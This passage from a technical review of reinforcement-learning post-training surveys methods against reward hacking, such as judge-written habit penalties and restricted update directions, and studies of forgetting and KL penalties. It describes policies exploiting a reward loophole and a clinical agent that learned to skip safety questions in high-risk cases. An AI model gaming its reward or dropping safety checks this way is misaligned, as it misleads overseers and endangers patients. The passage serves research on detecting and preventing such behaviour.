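Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, looks for exploitation during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses along with their rewards. If it finds an undesirable habit that the reward model seems to encourage, it writes a description of it. A smaller model then checks every new response for the habits on the current list. The training reward becomes

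$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - w\sum_j h_j(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $y$ the response, $r_{\text{RM}}$ the reward model's score and $w$ the weight of each penalty. The value $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $w = 0.5$, a response that shows two habits loses one point. The method drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

The method found 20 habits during counselling training. Without penalties, more than 90% of final replies showed at least one of these habits, and replies averaged more than four. Penalties brought that average below two. The benchmark score also stayed high in the multi-turn experiment and with the retrained reward model.

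Dynalize's main drawback is that it requires a judge call for every response. It also can't prevent new exploits, since it needs examples of an exploit before it can write a penalty. The share of replies starting with "Okay" grew even with Dynalize until a penalty for that opening was added to the list. The policy could in principle also learn to exploit the judge that applies the penalties.

#### Restricted update directions

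Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict how the weights can change. They first train the model briefly on clean supervised examples and find the main directions in which each weight matrix moves. During reinforcement learning, they replace the gradient $G$ of each matrix with

$$G_{\text{new}} = U\Lambda U^\top G.$$

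The columns of $U$ are the main output directions from the supervised stage, and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to those that accounted for more of the change. This removes the part of the update outside those directions.

The method was tested on single-turn mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. The prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. The table shows the model's true reward after the loophole was removed.

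| Method | Best score | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One permitted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five permitted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten permitted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training reached a measured reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps by using the loophole. With one permitted direction, the policy did not reach that level in 400 steps. With five or ten, it began exploiting the loophole around step 200. More directions give the policy more freedom both to learn and to find the loophole.

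The best scores differ by less than 0.04, so stopping ordinary training early would have captured most of the benefit. A lower learning rate might have delayed exploitation too, but Deng and colleagues did not test this. The method needs clean examples and could block useful skills that those examples don't cover. It could be used with PPO because it changes the gradients and not the reward, and an imitation stage could supply the examples. However, a multi-step agent may need to learn behaviour that is missing from its demonstrations.

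## Drift from the base model and loss of learned behaviour

A policy can earn its reward without exploiting flaws in the reward function and still get worse at things the reward does not measure. It may lose general abilities of the base model, such as translation, or a habit that the demonstrations taught, such as checking for danger before acting. Detecting both kinds of loss requires comparing the policy with both the base model and the imitation policy.

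### Two distances

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to ask a safety question before it acts.

| Policy | Probability of asking |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 |
| Imitation policy | 0.9 |
| Policy after PPO | 0.5 |

For this decision, the final policy has a KL divergence of zero from the base model and 0.51 nats from the imitation policy. A developer who compared the final agent only with the base model would see no drift, even though PPO had undone everything the agent had learned from the demonstrations.

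KL divergence also depends on which policy supplies the samples. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained policy, the two versions are

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\right], \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

Forward KL divergence grows when the trained policy stops giving answers that the starting model often gave, while reverse KL grows when the trained policy gives answers that the starting model rarely gave. PPO's penalty uses reverse KL because PPO already samples from the policy it is training.

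Scores on unrelated tasks measure lost abilities more directly, but a low score can also mean the model has stopped answering in the expected format. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a larger model's mathematics solutions. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, fell from 9.2% to 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the grader probably could not parse most of the answers.

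### Early cases

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a model to imitate human negotiations over items such as books and hats, then used REINFORCE to improve the deals it reached with a copy of itself. When they updated both copies, the dialogue diverged from human language because the reward depended only on the deal. They therefore kept one copy fixed and made a supervised update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

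OpenAI found a broader loss in InstructGPT. The PPO stage lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI's remedy was to add updates on the original pretraining text to the PPO objective:

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right],$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the added term. This greatly reduced the losses at little cost in reward. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. At 100 times the default strength, the reward dropped sharply and the reading scores still had not recovered.

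### Which stage does the damage?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* found that PPO improved a model's performance under changed rules while further imitation reduced it. Both runs started from the same imitation checkpoint, so the comparison can't show whether the initial imitation stage had already done some damage.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) looked for such damage in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an early draft that follows two models through both stages. The models played the same card game, combining four cards to make 24. Every face card counted as 10 in training, but the jack, queen and king counted as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The table shows success rates (%) under the changed rule.

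| Model | Best point during imitation | End of imitation | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |

PPO restored almost all of the performance Qwen had lost and 75% of what Llama had lost. (The draft gives 85% for Llama, which does not match its own scores.) Neither model ended above its earlier peak. The training loss kept falling throughout the imitation stage, so a developer who watched only that loss would have missed the decline in performance.

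The evidence for a fall and recovery is much stronger for Llama than for Qwen. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 234 hands, the size used in the follow-up study. At that size, Llama's fall is 2.7 standard errors and its recovery 2.1, while Qwen lost and regained six hands, which is well within chance variation. Picking the best of many checkpoints also exaggerates the peak and therefore the fall that follows.

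#### What changed in the weights

To find the cause, Jin and colleagues split each weight matrix into three parts,

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$, called singular vectors, are directions in the matrix's output and input. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix connects each input direction to its paired output direction. Both training stages rotated the singular vectors and left the singular values almost unchanged.

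Jin and colleagues then put the base model's directions back into the imitation-trained models. Doing this in the first quarter of the layers recovered 70% to 80% of performance under the changed rule. When they put the imitation stage's directions into the PPO-trained models, Llama's score fell from 16.2% to 10.6%, but Qwen's fell only from 19.8% to 19.0%.

These experiments are weaker evidence about the mechanism than they appear. If the singular values have hardly changed, restoring the base model's directions almost restores its original weights, so the result mainly shows that undoing imitation in some layers brings back the lost ability. Imitation and PPO also rotated the directions by similar amounts, so the size of the rotation doesn't show whether a change was harmful or useful.

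#### When reinforcement learning can repair the loss

The follow-up, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, started reinforcement learning from many checkpoints from the imitation stage. The table groups 16 GRPO runs with Qwen by starting checkpoint and gives average success rates in per cent.

| Starting checkpoint | Training rule, before GRPO | Changed rule, before GRPO | Changed rule, after GRPO |
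|---|---|---|---|
| 100–300 | 25.8 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| 400–1,100 | 41.7 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| 1,200–1,600 | 62.9 | 15.1 | 9.6 |

The pattern is hard to explain by chance, though most of the individual changes could be. All eight runs in the middle group improved under the changed rule, and all eight of the others got worse. PPO with Llama also helped only in a middle range, where the model succeeded on roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. The proposed explanation is that PPO needs a balance of successes and failures to learn from.

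The same study tested whether the pattern holds on ordinary benchmarks. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on written reasoning, then trained it on mathematics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
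| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| SuperGPQA (specialist knowledge) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| **Average** | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

The average score regained 85% of its loss, but this overstates the recovery because much of the gain came from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, where the model ended above its starting point. Instruction following had fallen the most and barely recovered, which would matter a great deal for an agent.

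Reinforcement learning can also damage a model without a prior imitation stage. After 400 steps of GRPO applied directly to the same base model, its safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5, while its mathematics scores rose slightly.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning and GRPO as alternatives, starting both from the same model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. GRPO used a success-only reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare how much earlier ability each method preserved at the same level of new skill. Models trained with GRPO kept nearly all of their earlier ability, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much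 more.

The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the base model, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments. In the image experiment, measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%. Lambert recommends using KL on the new task to estimate forgetting, but quotes the 96% figure from the image experiment.

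#### The closest successful policy

There are usually many ways to succeed at a task, and some are closer to the starting model than others. Suppose the starting model succeeds with probability $p$. Among policies that always succeed, the one with the lowest reverse KL keeps the successful answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Each successful answer becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the divergence is

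$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

For example, the starting model might give correct answer A with probability 0.6, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer otherwise. The closest policy to it that always answers correctly gives A 86% of the time and B 14%, at a divergence of 0.36 nats. If every demonstration shows B, a policy that imitates them perfectly has the same success rate but a divergence of 2.30 nats.

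Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one. In their experiments, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO did. A method that used other models' correct and incorrect answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own attempts rather than from penalising failures, which suggests that PPO should also preserve earlier abilities.

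The theory is less reassuring for a two-stage agent, because PPO starts from the imitation policy and stays close to it. If imitation has already replaced one behaviour with another, a success-only reward does not push PPO to restore the original. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning after imitation.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. KL is a useful warning sign, but developers still need to test the abilities they want to keep.

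### Can better demonstrations prevent the loss?

Several replies to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* attribute SFT's failure to generalize to the demonstrations used in training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure in the card game and in Sokoban, then tested whether the models were ignoring their instructions. In one test, the prompt told the model to write numbers for directions, but the game still accepted only the old words, such as "up". The model succeeded about as often as in the ordinary game, so it must have been ignoring the new instruction.

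The explanation of the commands had never varied across the training prompts, so the model could learn to imitate the demonstrations without using it. When Lin and colleagues used random words for the directions in each example and explained them in the prompt, models trained by imitation handled new commands well. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations helped with harder puzzles. With both changes, imitation matched or beat GRPO on their tests.

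*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also notes that the original study trained without long written reasoning. The paper distinguishes between keeping old abilities and learning skills that transfer to new situations, two things that many comparisons confuse. Lin and colleagues' result concerns transfer, so it does not show that varied prompts would protect an unrelated ability such as translation.

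Hou and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons gave imitation too little data. In their experiment, GRPO sampled eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while imitation used one correct solution. GRPO raised the average score on tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and imitation scored lower. When they enlarged the imitation set to about 138,000 attempts, as many as GRPO had used, imitation did about as well. About 98,000 of those attempts had wrong final answers, though they may have contained useful steps.

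These replies still rely on reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues got their best result when 90% of the solutions came from a model already trained with GRPO. Lin and colleagues collected their written reasoning from a model they had first trained with reinforcement learning. Both studies show that imitation can pass on the benefits of reinforcement learning once another model has acquired them.

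### How a better average hid a lost safety procedure

The medication-refill agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, described earlier, shows the opposite problem, in which reinforcement learning removes something the demonstrations taught. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, can ask about findings such as poor kidney function or side effects, then has to approve, change, refuse or escalate the request. The reward is

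$$R = U - 0.03\,n,$$

where $U$ is the value of the final decision given the patient's hidden risk and $n$ is the number of questions. Splitting the earlier scores by type of case shows how the average hid the loss.

| | After imitation | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value, all 60 cases | 0.318 | 0.431 | +0.113 |
| Average value, 7 high-risk cases | 0.195 | 0.032 | −0.163 |
| Average value, other 53 cases (calculated) | 0.33 | 0.48 | +0.15 |
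| Questions per case | 2.8 | 1.3 | −1.5 |

Asking 1.5 fewer questions raised the average score by 0.045 per case, or 40% of the overall gain. The rest came from decisions that scored better on average. High-risk cases made up 12% of the test, so their decline lowered the overall average by 0.019, while the other cases raised it by 0.132. GRPO would have produced no overall gain if high-risk cases had made up about 48% of the test.

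The shortcut of asking fewer questions was not even the best policy under this reward. The researchers could calculate the ideal sequence of questions for each case, and it included far more questions than the GRPO-trained agent asked. The agent probably learned to ask less because doing so gave an immediate gain in most cases, while safety questions helped in only a few.

Repeated sampling would also have hidden the damage, because both before and after GRPO the agent produced at least one near-ideal attempt in 12 for every high-risk case. An agent that follows the right procedure only 20% of the time has a 93% chance of doing so at least once in 12 attempts. After GRPO, the agent could still follow the procedure but no longer did so reliably, which matters because a patient gets only one attempt.

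The size of the loss is very uncertain because the evidence comes from only seven high-risk cases and one training run. Training with PPO would create the same incentive to ask fewer questions, though perhaps a weaker one, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small differences such as the penalty for asking a question.

### Tuning the KL penalty

A KL penalty can preserve a demonstrated habit only if it is strong enough to outweigh the reward for dropping the habit. Suppose the imitation policy asks a safety question 90% of the time, and skipping it raises the average reward by 0.03. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta$, the optimal policy's odds of skipping the question are $e^{0.03/\beta}$ times the imitation policy's odds.

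| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of skipping the question |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 69% |
| 0.005 | 98% |

All three values are within the range developers use. A penalty that seems reasonable relative to a final reward of 1 can therefore fail to preserve a habit that reduces the reward by only a few hundredths of a point. Raising $\beta$ preserves the habit but also slows useful learning, so correcting the reward may be better.

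The reference model determines which behaviour the penalty protects. In this example, a penalty towards the imitation policy favours asking the question. If the base model asked only half the time, a penalty towards it would help undo the demonstrations. Using the base model as the reference makes more sense when imitation has damaged general abilities, but it may not be enough to restore them. OpenAI tried GPT-3 as the reference for InstructGPT and got results similar to those with the imitation policy.

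The penalty also covers only situations that occur during training. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL measured on an old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. KL measured on the current task gives this protection only if the two tasks' data are similar. A penalty calculated on shopping pages may therefore do little to protect translation. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), GRPO's standard KL penalty had only a modest effect when a model learned a series of visual tasks.

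#### Why some developers drop the penalty

Removing the penalty saves the memory and computing time needed for the reference model. It also lets the policy move further from the imitation policy, which helps if that policy is poor. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. When a program checks the result, developers have less need to guard against a flawed reward model.

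Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments give some support for removing the KL penalty, since models trained with GRPO forgot little without it. But they tested models of up to 7 billion parameters without an imitation stage, and preventing forgetting is only one reason to use a penalty. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's TextWorld experiments with PPO, a stronger penalty led to higher success and steadier training. Li, Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO on WebShop, and the runs still collapsed. The case for removing it is therefore weakest for a PPO agent that learned a safety procedure in the imitation stage, when following that procedure adds little to the reward.

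### Continued imitation, replay and subgroup scores

Developers can also keep training on the behaviour they want to preserve. Adding the imitation loss to PPO protects demonstrated habits, and it stabilised the robot policies described earlier. OpenAI added pretraining text, which protects the base model's abilities. An agent at risk of losing both may need both kinds of data. Each extra term also pulls the policy towards old behaviour, so giving it too much weight can keep the agent from improving on its demonstrations.

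Replay means mixing examples of earlier tasks into later training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified model that replay affects the two stages differently. In supervised training, if 10% of the examples show the old behaviour, the best-fitting model produces it 10% of the time. Without replay, the old behaviour disappears. In the version of reinforcement learning studied there, the objective already includes the old behaviour, so replay does not change the ideal policy and matters only because a finite batch can miss that behaviour. If the behaviour appears in 1% of attempts, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of missing it. An ordinary task reward does not include old behaviour in this way, so PPO agents may still need replay.

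Another option is to reduce the damage during imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on answers from a GRPO-trained model preserved old abilities as well as GRPO itself did. Answers that the model could plausibly have written itself require less change to the model than a stronger model's answers. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* tested a form of imitation that blocks changes along the main directions of the weight matrices. Averaged over 12 checkpoints, success under the changed card rule rose only from 10.1% to 11.7%.

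None of these methods shows whether a rare but important behaviour has survived. Checking that requires scoring the cases that depend on it separately. Seven cases are too few, because with success rates near 50%, it takes about 50 cases per group for a drop of 20 percentage points to reach two standard errors. If high-risk cases make up 12% of requests, a random sample would need more than 400 requests to include 50 of them, so selecting high-risk cases deliberately takes fewer requests.

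A subgroup's average can also be misleading. In another experiment from the clinical study, the researchers removed 70% of the high-risk demonstrations for a diagnosis task. GRPO with extra credit for informative questions then raised the average value on high-risk cases from −0.285 to 0.092, but the number of high-risk cases in which the agent produced at least one near-ideal attempt in 12 fell from all 14 to 2. The agent avoided the worst decisions more often but rarely followed the full procedure. Developers can catch this by checking which questions the agent asked before each decision as well as how the decision scored.
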